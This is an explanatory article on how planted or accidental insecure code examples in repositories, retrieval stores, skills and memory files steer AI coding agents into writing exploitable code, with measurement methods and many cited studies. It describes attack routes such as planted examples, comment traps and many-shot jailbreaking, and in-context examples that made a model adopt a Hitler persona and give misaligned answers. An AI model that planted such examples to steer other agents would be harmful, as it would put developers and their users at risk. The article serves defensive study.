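# Steering AI coding agents through planted examples instead of injected instructions

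## How examples steer a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with tools to search a repository (a software project's files), edit those files and run commands. Two widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent looks through the project, writes the code and often runs the tests. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents every day at work.

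The code an agent writes depends a good deal on what it has just read. If the existing code checks user input in a certain way, the new code tends to do the same, and it may omit the check if the existing code does. Someone who controls part of what the agent reads can therefore influence its work without giving it instructions.

### How an agent gathers its context

The model inside an agent gets all its information about the project from its context, which is the text available to it when it writes. The harness, the software around the model, assembles this text and supplies the model's tools, standing instructions and permissions.

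*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how Codex handles a request. The harness starts with a prompt that holds the standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. Software converts this prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens in response. These form either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one user request. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a file that the agent opened early on is still in the context when it starts to write.

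Long sessions complicate this a little. A model can take in only so much text at once, so code can drop out of its context and come back. When Claude Code nears the limit, it replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, it then re-reads up to five of the files it has read or edited, choosing those with the most recent changes.

Before the user types anything, Claude Code loads several things into its context: the project memory file (such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which holds guidance about the project), memory from earlier sessions, the names of connected tools and a short description of each available skill. A skill is a package of instructions, examples and scripts that adds an ability to an agent. The agent loads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it. Users can also give the agent links to documentation, and those pages are added to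 the context like any other file.

Most of the code in an agent's context comes from searching, and products differ in how they search. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes an agent that moves through the live files much as an engineer would: it lists directories, looks for exact strings and follows references between files. The alternative is to retrieve code by meaning, a method that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, explained in its documentation. The software cuts the project into chunks such as functions, converts each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the vectors in a database. It also converts each question into a vector, and the database returns the chunks with the nearest vectors. In an example from GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing*, a search for "user authentication" can find code that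 mentions only "login validation".

Cursor has since dropped the method. In the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, the company said in August 2026 that search now runs directly on the user's files and that it no longer computes vectors of their code. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* (2026), by contrast, lists vector search as implemented and available to its agentic chat.

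Agents mostly look for code that does a similar job. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,305 agent runs on programming tasks built from real security flaws. Of the agents' search queries, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. The agents came across the relevant safeguard, meaning the code that enforces a security rule such as a bounds check or a permission check, in only 27–36% of runs. When the repository also contained an insecure example, meaning existing code with a security flaw that a model could copy, the agents came across it in 43–51% of runs.

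### One stream of text

The model receives everything the harness gathers as a single sequence, with some labels marking the channel each text came through. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each item in the initial prompt has one of four roles, which sets how much weight its content should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Tool output has its own item type. None of these labels records which of a project's contributors wrote a function in a file.

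In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that all seven coding assistants they studied gathered context automatically, and that developers could not view, limit or log it. The assistants joined code from different authors into flat strings without marking where each piece came from. Developers can now see more of the context, at least in Claude Code, where a command breaks down the current context by category and lists the memory files in it.

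The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that a language model doesn't separate data from instructions internally and only predicts the next token. A model can at most learn a tendency to give tool output less authority than the user's request, whereas a database can guarantee that it will never treat a user's input as a command.

Even a perfect ranking of authority would settle little about what an agent should imitate. A user who asks for a new function usually wants the agent to ignore any instructions in the project's files but follow the patterns there.

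### Imitation, and why developers want it

Suppose a shop's software contains these three functions:

```python
def record_order(order):
    order.date = today().strftime("%Y-%m-%d")

def record_refund(refund):
    refund.date = today().strftime("%Y-%m-%d")

def record_delivery(delivery):
    delivery.date = today().strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
```

A developer asks the agent for a fourth function, to record cancellations, and doesn't mention dates. The agent opens the file and writes a function that stores the date as year, month and day, using the same call as the other three and very likely a name that begins with `record_`. No project rule requires this. The model has picked up the pattern from its context, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and have several competing theories about why it happens.

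Almost any developer would be pleased with that result. A project with four date formats is harder to search, sort and repair than a project with one, and a newcomer who reads the neighbouring code before adding to it is doing the job properly. Vendors encourage the habit. Anthropic's *Best practices* tells Claude Code users to refer to specific files and point to example patterns. Anthropic's *Prompt library* includes a prompt that asks the agent to study how the project handles messages from GitHub, then build a handler for the payment company Stripe in the same way. The advice beside it begins "Point at code you already like" and explains that Claude matches the project's conventions when it has a reference, but falls back on general best practices when it doesn't.

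Independent developers report the same experience. Simon Willison, who writes about his work with coding agents, has them download a second project just for reference, because showing an agent relevant code is often the best way to explain a problem.

Anthropic's explanation also implies a risk, because if a reference moves the agent away from general good practice and towards local convention, the outcome is only as good as that convention. The agent may also follow existing code without being pointed to it. Anthropic notes that for small additions, Claude finds where similar code is by itself and puts the new code alongside it.

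Yu and colleagues describe a case in which the existing code shown to a model determined whether the code it wrote was secure. The task, from the image library libjpeg-turbo, was to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. Other image readers in the library reject a width or height of zero, but the request did not mention this. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 several selections of code from the project. With four selections that lacked such a check, in every run the model's code passed all the functional tests but failed on a GIF of zero width. With a selection that included the check from the reader for another image format, the model reproduced the check, and its code was secure in every run.

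### Orders, examples and harmless-looking edits

The date functions also help to separate three ways of influencing an agent through what it reads.

An injected instruction is a command hidden in material that the model was only meant to read. Security researchers also call it indirect prompt injection. In the shop's software, it might be a comment telling any AI that opens the file to write dates with the month first. The comment does nothing when the program runs, so it works only if the model obeys it. Because the command is written out as a sentence, a person or a filter looking for commands can find it.

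A planted example is code, configuration or a test file that someone places where a model will read it, so that the model imitates or reuses it. Here the same person would add a working function that writes the month first, and wait for the agent to copy it. The file contains no sentence addressed to the agent, and the agent breaks no instruction by copying the format. A reviewer might still object that the function is poor or inconsistent code. Filters that look for commands would find none here, so their record against injected instructions does not necessarily apply to planted examples.

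The third way is to edit the code without even changing the program's behaviour. Renaming a variable, for example, can change the model's next suggestion. Štorek and colleagues used this effect to draw flawed code from assistants. An agent repeats the visible content of a planted example, but with this kind of edit, a reviewer who compares the altered file with the flawed code that follows may see no resemblance.

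### Where examples can enter, and who can write there

An example can reach a model from inside the project or from well outside it, and different people can plant it in each case.

| Point of entry | How the example reaches the model | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It shapes the model's weights before any task begins | Anyone whose published code the model's developer collects, and the developer |
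| Repository | The agent opens the file, or a search returns it | People with commit rights (permission to change the project), outsiders whose changes a maintainer accepts, authors of bundled dependencies, other agents |
| Retrieval store | A similarity search returns it | Anyone who can write to the sources that the store indexes, and whoever runs the store |
| Skill documentation | The harness loads the skill when a task seems to call for it | The skill's author, and whoever publishes or updates the package that contains it |
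| Stored memory | The harness loads it at the start of a session | The user, teammates who can edit a shared memory file, the agent itself |

An example in the training data acts through the model's weights, so deleting a file from the project does not remove the example's effect. The other four sources act through the context, and the people who control them are often closer to the developer than the word "attacker" suggests. Štorek and colleagues assume a malicious contributor who already has commit rights, and they cite recent software supply chain incidents as a reason to take this threat seriously.

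Strangers can supply content to a coding agent more easily through skills. Claude Code users can install plugins, which bundle skills with other tools, and Anthropic notes that these come from the community as well as from the company. Large organisations face the question of who controls the available skills and plugins early on, and Anthropic suggests starting with an approved set.

Memory is the entry point that an agent can fill itself. Anthropic advises teams to keep CLAUDE.md under version control so everyone can add to it. In its prompt library, it also suggests asking the agent, after it has followed a pattern, to write that pattern into CLAUDE.md so that future sessions match it without the reference. This saves work when the pattern is good, but a bad pattern that began in one function would become guidance that loads at the start of every session, and it would stay in CLAUDE.md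 after someone had fixed the original function.

### Planted flaws and accidental ones

Large projects contain accidental security flaws, and much of the direct evidence on imitation concerns these. Sun and colleagues studied only accidental flaws, though they note that deliberate planting would exploit the same mechanism. Yu and colleagues used snapshots of real projects taken just before a known flaw was fixed. In 74 of their 145 tasks, the snapshot contained other code with the same weakness. When they inserted insecure examples into a context, they took them from this existing code rather than writing their own.

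A flawed example should have the same effect on a coding agent whether it was planted or accidental, as long as the text and its location are the same. A study of accidental flaws therefore gives evidence of how strongly a planted one would influence the agent. It gives much less evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because an attacker can choose what to write and where to put it, which ought to raise the odds, but also has to get the code past reviewers, which lowers them. A team that finds either kind of flaw can repair the code and any copies of it. If the flaw was planted, the team also has to ask who had write access and what else that person changed.

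### How researchers measure the damage

Studies of this subject classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software flaw. Each type, or CWE class, has a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the permitted directory, and CWE-863 covers permission checks that give the wrong result. The separate CVE catalogue lists individual flaws in specific products.

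Researchers can check a generated program for a flaw with an exploit test, which runs the program, sends it hostile input and checks for a definite effect. Sun and colleagues, for example, count path traversal only if the application reads a marker file they placed out of bounds or writes attacker-controlled content outside its directory. A successful exploit proves that the flaw is there, but a program may still have the flaw if the exploit fails. When Yu and colleagues tried variants of their exploits on a sample of 40 tasks, a variant worked on 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original attack.

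Static analysis, which automatically checks code for known flaw patterns without running it, takes less effort than exploit testing. Yu and colleagues applied both methods to 28,984 generated programs that worked correctly, and the two disagreed on 36.8% of them. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the exploit broke. It also flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the exploit, though some of those warnings may have been right about flaws that the exploit failed to trigger. Flaw rates from static analysis alone are therefore not directly comparable to rates from exploit tests.

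The main measure in what follows is the secure pass rate, the share of generated programs that work and also resist the study's exploits. With a set of tasks *T*, and *n* attempts at each task, it is

$$\text{secure pass rate} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{s(t)}{n}$$

where *s(t)* is the number of attempts at task *t* that pass the functional tests and withstand every exploit. Take four tasks with three attempts each, twelve programs in all. If the tasks yield 3, 2, 1 and 0 secure programs, the rate is (3/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0/3) / 4, or 50%. Now suppose that the researchers repeat the experiment with one insecure example in the repository:

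| Outcome | Without the insecure example | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Works and resists the exploits | 6 | 3 |
| Works but falls to an exploit | 4 | 7 |
| Does not build or does not work | 2 | 2 |
| Functional pass rate | 83% | 83% |
| Secure pass rate | 50% | 25% |

The programs in the second row are correct but exploitable. In this invented case, the secure pass rate drops by 25 percentage points while the functional pass rate stays the same, so a team that runs only functional tests would not notice the drop in security.

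Studies use different standards for whether code "works." Yu and colleagues require a program to pass functional tests. They also checked that a program that refuses every request fails these tests, since it would otherwise look perfectly secure. In one of their two experiments, on existing C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues require only that the project still builds, because their task descriptions do not specify every detail of what the code should do.

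Papers written from the attacker's side usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal. Each study defines that goal for itself. If the goal is working code with an exploitable flaw, the right-hand column of the table gives a success rate of 7 in 12, or 58%. But 4 in 12 programs, or 33%, had such a flaw with no insecure example in the repository, so the example accounts for only 25 of those 58 percentage points.

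## Why language models repeat errors in their context

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, and its training text includes a lot of poor code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) argues that buggy code in such data tends to precede more buggy code. A model that predicts well will therefore continue a buggy file with more bugs. A developer who asks for a new function wants the best code the model can write, which may be quite different from the most likely continuation of the file.

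Researchers explain in-context learning in two main ways. Some point to circuits they have found inside the network that copy earlier patterns. Others treat the model as if it were inferring what kind of document it is continuing and who might have written it. Both accounts can be true, since they describe the same process at different levels, but they lead to different predictions about a planted example. Copying alone should make the agent repeat the flaw it has read. If the model also infers something about the author, its code might get worse in ways the example didn't show.

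### Circuits that copy

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text in layers. Many of these layers contain attention heads, components that use earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied one type, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

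This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token. The second finds an earlier token that came right after a copy of the current one, and raises the probability that it comes next. In the shop software, suppose the model has just written `today()` in the new function for cancellations. The call to `strftime` followed `today()` three times earlier in the file, so an induction head will raise its probability here. The same heads also seem to match patterns loosely, which would help a model repeat a pattern when the names have changed.

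The rule works on any tokens, including random ones, regardless of whether the earlier text was good. If three neighbouring functions take a file name from the user and open the file without a permission check, copying makes the same sequence more likely in the fourth.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the point in training where the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement happened at that point too. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

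*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the direct evidence a little. Switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are still far smaller than the ones in commercial coding agents. Other heads probably contribute too. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate.

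### Inference about the author

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) started from the observation that documents are coherent. A model can better predict the next word of a recipe or a legal contract if it works out early which of the two it is reading. A model that has learned to do this can also infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. The researchers trained models on a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and the models learned from examples in context. So did LSTMs, an older kind of network without a transformer's attention heads, which suggests that induction heads are not the only possible route to in-context learning.

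Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a model starts with a 10% "belief" that a careless programmer wrote the project. A careless programmer leaves a certain flaw in 80% of functions and a careful one in 20%, so each flawed function is four times likelier to come from the careless one. The odds of a careless author after *n* flawed examples are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 4^{n}$$

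and the belief is the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the model writes its next function as this author would, the chance of a flaw rises as well:

| Flawed examples read | Odds of a careless author | Belief that the author is careless | Chance that the next function has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 73% |

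A function that includes the safeguard lowers the belief. With these numbers, it divides the odds by four, so one good example after three flawed ones would bring the belief back down to 64%. "Belief" here is only a number that describes how the model's output shifts, and the account doesn't require the network to hold an opinion about anyone.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a refined version of this calculation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular personality, then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same spirit. Their formula for the effect of *N* examples is

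$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *b* stands for the starting odds, *γ* for the weight of an example and *α* for a discount that makes each further example count for less. With no discount, this is the calculation in the table. With *α* at 0.5, another invented value, the belief after one, two and three flawed examples would be 31%, 44% and 55%.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve in which behaviour changes little over the first few examples, then shifts quickly and levels off. Across five personalities, its predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour. The same build-up of evidence helps explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a very long series of examples leads a model to give answers it would normally refuse.

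This strongly supports the inference account, but the evidence comes from questions with two possible answers, which are simpler than source files. The formula also fits averages better than individual responses. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the approach to ordinary prose and finds that models' behaviour still follows a predictable path, at least in simple cases. However, the strength of the evidence varies enormously from one text to another, so we shouldn't expect a fixed ratio between the number of insecure functions in a project and the number an agent adds.

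### Buggy code in the prompt

OpenAI reported an early case in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex. Codex was then a family of models trained on public code, not today's agent. The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests. These solutions had ordinary bugs, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a character. The researchers then placed three solved problems before each of 158 tasks, with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly buggy.

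The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the drop in quality was greater for larger models. *Inverse Scaling* reports that the larger models still wrote more correct code overall. Adding an instruction to write correct code, even if the earlier code had bugs, helped only a little.

The three examples always came from other problems, so the models couldn't copy a wrong answer to the current task. This fits the inference account better than literal copying. The OpenAI team also considered a more mundane explanation, that the models did worse because the input was unfamiliar. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code.

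Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the opening lines of a function to finish, sometimes with an error made by switching one operator to its opposite, such as a plus to a minus. CodeGen-2B, a code model with about two billion parameters, produced a program that passed the tests 54.9% of the time with the correct opening and 3.1% of the time with the altered one. It did better with no opening lines at all, passing 9.3% of the time, than with the altered ones.

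That collapse is a poor measure of imitation because the wrong operator was already part of the function, and the model had to write code that made up for it, which is sometimes impossible. When the researchers had another model rewrite the most suspicious line first, the pass rate recovered to 24.9%. A coding agent that reads an insecure function and then writes a separate function has an easier task, because the new function can be secure whatever the old one contains.

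A repeated bug may also come from a model's weights. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes how GPT-3.5 reproduced the original faulty call when asked to complete code from a project with a known bug. Public repositories keep old versions of code alongside the corrected ones, so a model may have memorised the faulty version in training. To show that the context caused the error, researchers have to run the same task with and without the bad example.

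*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on much newer models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model retried 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first try, with or without a wrong solution in the conversation. Accuracy on the next attempt fell by 36% on average when the wrong solution appeared as the model's own answer in five earlier turns, and by 45% when the user suggested it. Each model had its own set of failed problems, so the results can't be used to rank the three.

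Claude also had a strong tendency to copy correct examples. On five other problems, the researchers supplied a working solution that used an unusual strategy. One problem was to decide whether a three-letter string was close enough to "abc", and the sample solution listed the result for every possible string. Claude's first solution had counted the letters out of place, which is neater and more general, but after seeing the list, Claude repeated it exactly. On three of the five problems, after five earlier turns with the sample solution, Claude wrote an identical program in all 50 attempts.

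### False labels and where the copying happens

Imitation is easier to distinguish from confusion in classification tasks than in programming, because the possible answers are fixed, whereas a program can fail in many ways. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of labelled text, such as sentences sorted by sentiment. In each set, the labels were either all correct or all wrong, and when they were wrong, every example of a class had the same false label. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, its mistakes increasingly followed the false scheme, so the model was imitating the examples rather than guessing.

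The researchers then read off a provisional answer from each layer of the network. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged around the 14th layer. Leaving out the layers after the 16th raised accuracy with false examples to 47.7%, so the model's answers partway through were right more often than its final ones.

Halawi and colleagues traced some of the damage to attention heads in the later layers that attend to false labels and copy them. Removing five of these false induction heads, about 1% of the model's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9% and barely affected accuracy with true ones. This is the most direct link between copying circuits and repeated errors, although more than half of the gap has other causes.

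Later studies differ on how readily small models adopt a false labeling scheme. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they never learn to invert their labels. Its models matched inverted sentiment labels about half the time, as guessing between two labels would. The paper also reports that no answer matched both the true label and its inverse, but this is true by definition. Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, found that Llama-3.1-8B adopted shuffled sentiment labels along much the same S-shaped curve as it adopted personalities.

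Nam and colleagues found still stronger copying on difficult multiple-choice science questions. They gave seven open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, a conversation in which the assistant had given the same wrong answer ten times. When the models then answered incorrectly, they chose that answer 75–99% of the time. The researchers had picked this wrong answer at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they would have made anyway.

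### From narrow examples to general behaviour

A more troubling possibility under the inference account is that narrow examples could change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. This concern began with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

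In early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether examples in context could have a similar effect (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). They put short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. Each fact, such as his birthplace or taste in music, was true and harmless on its own. In separate conversations, they asked the model five questions about its identity and five unrelated ones, including what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 times each. A second model scored the answers to the unrelated questions for alignment from 0 to 100, with low scores for harmful or disturbing views.

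With about six facts in its context, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, its alignment score on the five original questions fell from about 92 to about 53, although none of the facts concerned politics or ethics. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as readily, but its score on the five original questions fell only to between 70 and 80. Mixing ordinary AI assistant answers in with the biographical facts slowed the shift, much as a good example lowers the odds in the calculation above.

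Three other sets of narrow examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples must point to a coherent character that is common in the training data to have an effect. It is unclear whether a careless programmer is such a character. The examples that did have an effect were true facts about a notorious person, so the result is weak evidence that a few insecure functions would change an agent's behavior outside the code it writes.

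We also can't safely assume that results from fine-tuning apply to examples in the context. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 combinations of model and training data. Harm after fine-tuning decreased with the distance between a question and the training data in the original model's internal representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This pattern disappeared when a prompt induced the harmful persona instead. Li and colleagues conclude that the two effects are fundamentally different, whereas Berczi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and in-context examples act on the same underlying belief. Until this disagreement is resolved, software teams have better evidence for the narrower concern that bad code in the context leads to more bad code.

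### Whether newer models resist bad examples

Much of this evidence comes from old or small models. Developers now train models to complete tasks as well as to continue text, so newer models may have learned to ignore bad examples. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. The researchers edited the conversation to control how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong.

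The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got worse. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before they answered stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, may weaken its tendency to continue text in the most likely way. The software also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model approached each turn afresh.

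The second explanation would do little to reassure users of coding agents. The Qwen3 models never referred to their earlier answers in their reasoning, and removing the history also helped models without reasoning. But an agent that adds a function to a project can't ignore the existing code, because matching that code is part of the task.

Other results suggest that reasoning offers only partial protection. Nam and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering, but a wrong answer in the context still lowered its accuracy on geometry problems. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a related weakness in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The larger models could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked to, but they often failed to recover when such thoughts were inserted into their own reasoning.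 An agent might likewise flag an insecure function in a code review and still imitate it when writing other code.

Developers can train models to resist errors in their context. Nam and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and put wrong answers into the conversation during training. When tested with bad context, these models scored 43–60% higher than models trained the same way without the planted errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave much less protection and could do harm. In the worst case, it lowered one model's accuracy on science questions from 72% to 14% when the user suggested a wrong answer, whereas training with planted errors raised it to 92%.

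None of that training involved code, which poses a harder problem. A model can learn to disregard a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question without losing any useful information. But an insecure function may still be a good guide to the project's names, date format and error messages. A model that resists insecure examples has to follow those conventions without copying the flaw, even when both appear in the same few lines.

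## Experiments that show a model one insecure example

Several studies since 2021 have compared the code that models write with and without an insecure example, or made a similar comparison. Most suggest that the example is harmful, but one found no significant effect in any of the six models it tested.

### Code completion and next-edit suggestions

GitHub Copilot began as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines of a program. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave it unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a well-known type of flaw. About 44% of its suggestions in the main experiment were vulnerable. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) replicated the study on later versions of Copilot and found a rate of 27% for Python, down from 37%.

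A few of the 2021 scenarios suggest how nearby code affects Copilot's output. In one, Copilot had to check whether a user of a web application was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 valid suggestions contained hard-coded credentials. When the file already loaded its database credentials from the system's environment, which is good practice, only 1 of 22 did. The researchers suggested that good code tends to appear beside other good code, which fits the inference account of in-context learning. A simpler explanation is that Copilot already had credentials and didn't need to make any up. In a scenario about database commands, the same change didn't help, with 8 flawed suggestions out of 25 compared with 6 out of 25 before. Naming a respected Python developer as the file's author gave 4 out of 25, while naming the study's own lead author gave 11 out of 24. Each scenario had too few suggestions for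 these results to prove much.

*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2025) tested the effect of bad code more directly. Developers often disable code by turning it into a comment and leave it in the file. The paper found such commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects. This code never runs, but an assistant reads it along with the rest of the file.

The researchers took 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL, a static analysis tool, had found a defect. They cut the defective lines from each file and put them back as a comment near the gap. Copilot or Cursor, using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then filled the gap, and CodeQL checked whether the original defect had returned. For comparison, the researchers ran the same files without an added comment, and again with harmless commented-out code of the same length.

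Without an added comment, the defect appeared in 39–59% of files, depending on the tool and model. The defective comment increased that number in every combination of tool, model and position, by 21–25% on average. The largest increase was 58%, from 416 files to 658, or 24 percentage points. The harmless comment always led to fewer defects than the defective one. Even half of the defective snippet raised the count, as did a complete snippet labeled as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues conclude that the assistants fill in partial patterns and don't merely copy text.

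The software around the model also affected the results. In Copilot, the defective comment had much more effect when it came after the gap than before it, with both models. In Cursor, the same two models did not show this pattern.

Telling the models not to refer to commented-out code reduced the number of defects by 5–22%, which Huang and colleagues consider inadequate. That range understates the benefit, because many of the remaining defects would have appeared even without the commented-out code. The instruction removed about a quarter of the extra defects that came with the commented-out code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more than half for GPT-4o.

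Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities, and these reappeared less often than most other kinds. The example was also a disabled copy of the code originally in the gap the model had to fill, so it could not have been more relevant. The study therefore shows that a model will restore a flaw from such a copy, which is a narrower finding than that it will imitate a flaw in a neighbouring function.

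Besides autocompleting code, newer editors propose the developer's next change, using recent edits, recently viewed files and code from elsewhere in the project. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether flaws in these sources reach the suggestions. For each source, they ran Zeta, an open model made for the Zed editor, ten times on each of ten cases. They also tried each case once in each of four editors: Cursor, Copilot, Trae and Zed.

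In one set of cases, a recent edit contained an insecure database command, while the code around the cursor used a safe form. Zeta suggested the insecure form in 33% of runs. The four editors averaged 55%, with 80% in Cursor and none out of ten in Zed. In another set, the project's test code opened files without checking the path, and every suggestion for the production code had the same flaw.

The researchers didn't repeat the cases behind the 100% result with clean test code, so the assistants might have left out the path check regardless. Zeta chose weak cryptography in 90% of runs even with nothing insecure in its context. Each source also came with a different type of flaw, so we can't use the rates to rank the sources. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their scenarios to trigger the problem, and that the rates don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary work. Their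 survey suggests that reviewers would miss some of these flaws. Of 269 respondents, most of them professional developers, 81% had noticed insecure suggestions, but only 12% explicitly checked suggestions for security.

### One example in a controlled context

Yu and colleagues ran a much better controlled test of a single insecure example. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks from 51 projects and covers seven programming languages and 28 CWE classes.

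To build a task, security experts took a snapshot of a project from before a fix and removed the code that the fix would change, typically about ten lines. They described what the missing code should do, without mentioning any attack or defence. The model has to fill the gap using this description, the rest of the file and whatever other project code the researchers include, without being told that the task concerns security.

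Each task has functional tests and a working exploit. The researchers ran both on the original flawed code and on the official fix. Both versions had to pass the tests, and the exploit had to work only on the flawed code. A reviewer also wrote another secure version before seeing the fix, and it passed every check in 143 of the 145 tasks. This extra check was useful because a test that accepts only the official fix would count other good solutions as failures.

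The tasks are difficult. Given only the unfinished file, six models wrote working code 57% of the time, but their secure pass rate was just 13%. Adding the code that experts had marked as relevant (the safeguards and the path that untrusted input takes to a dangerous operation) raised the secure pass rate to 25%. Even then, 38% of the programs were correct but exploitable.

The main experiment with insecure examples started from this expert-chosen context. For the 74 tasks whose projects contained an insecure example, the researchers inserted one at a random position. It processed the same untrusted input as the missing code, lacked the necessary check and was exploitable in the same way. The share of correct but exploitable programs rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still in the context. With three models and three attempts per task, that is about 42 more programs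 out of 666. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised the share by 0.6 points, or about four programs.

| Change to the context | Measure | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Add one insecure example to the expert-chosen context | Correct but exploitable | +6.3 |
| Add one insecure example to a context that Claude Code selected | Correct but exploitable | +4.8 |
| Add irrelevant code of the same length as the example | Correct but exploitable | +0.6 |
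| Add 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code | Correct but exploitable | at most +0.9 |
| Remove one type of safeguard from the expert-chosen context | Secure pass rate | −3.9 to −8.1 |
| Add the missing safeguards to Claude Code's selection | Secure pass rate | +5.9 |

The control with irrelevant code shows that the example's content mattered, and that its length and position explain little of the effect. But the example also contained relevant names, calls and structure, so this control doesn't fully isolate the flaw. A stricter control would insert a repaired copy of the same function. The edits were exploratory and outside the study's 18 planned comparisons, so the 6.3-point figure is best treated as an estimate.

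An effect of this size adds modestly to a large existing problem. Models wrote many exploitable programs even without an added example, often because they hadn't seen the right safeguard. Yu and colleagues classified 21,945 correct but exploitable programs from their wider comparison of ways to select context. For 44% of these programs, the context lacked the safeguards that the task needed, and 19% closely resembled an insecure example in the context. The 19% figure is rough because the automatic label for imitation was right only 72% of the time.

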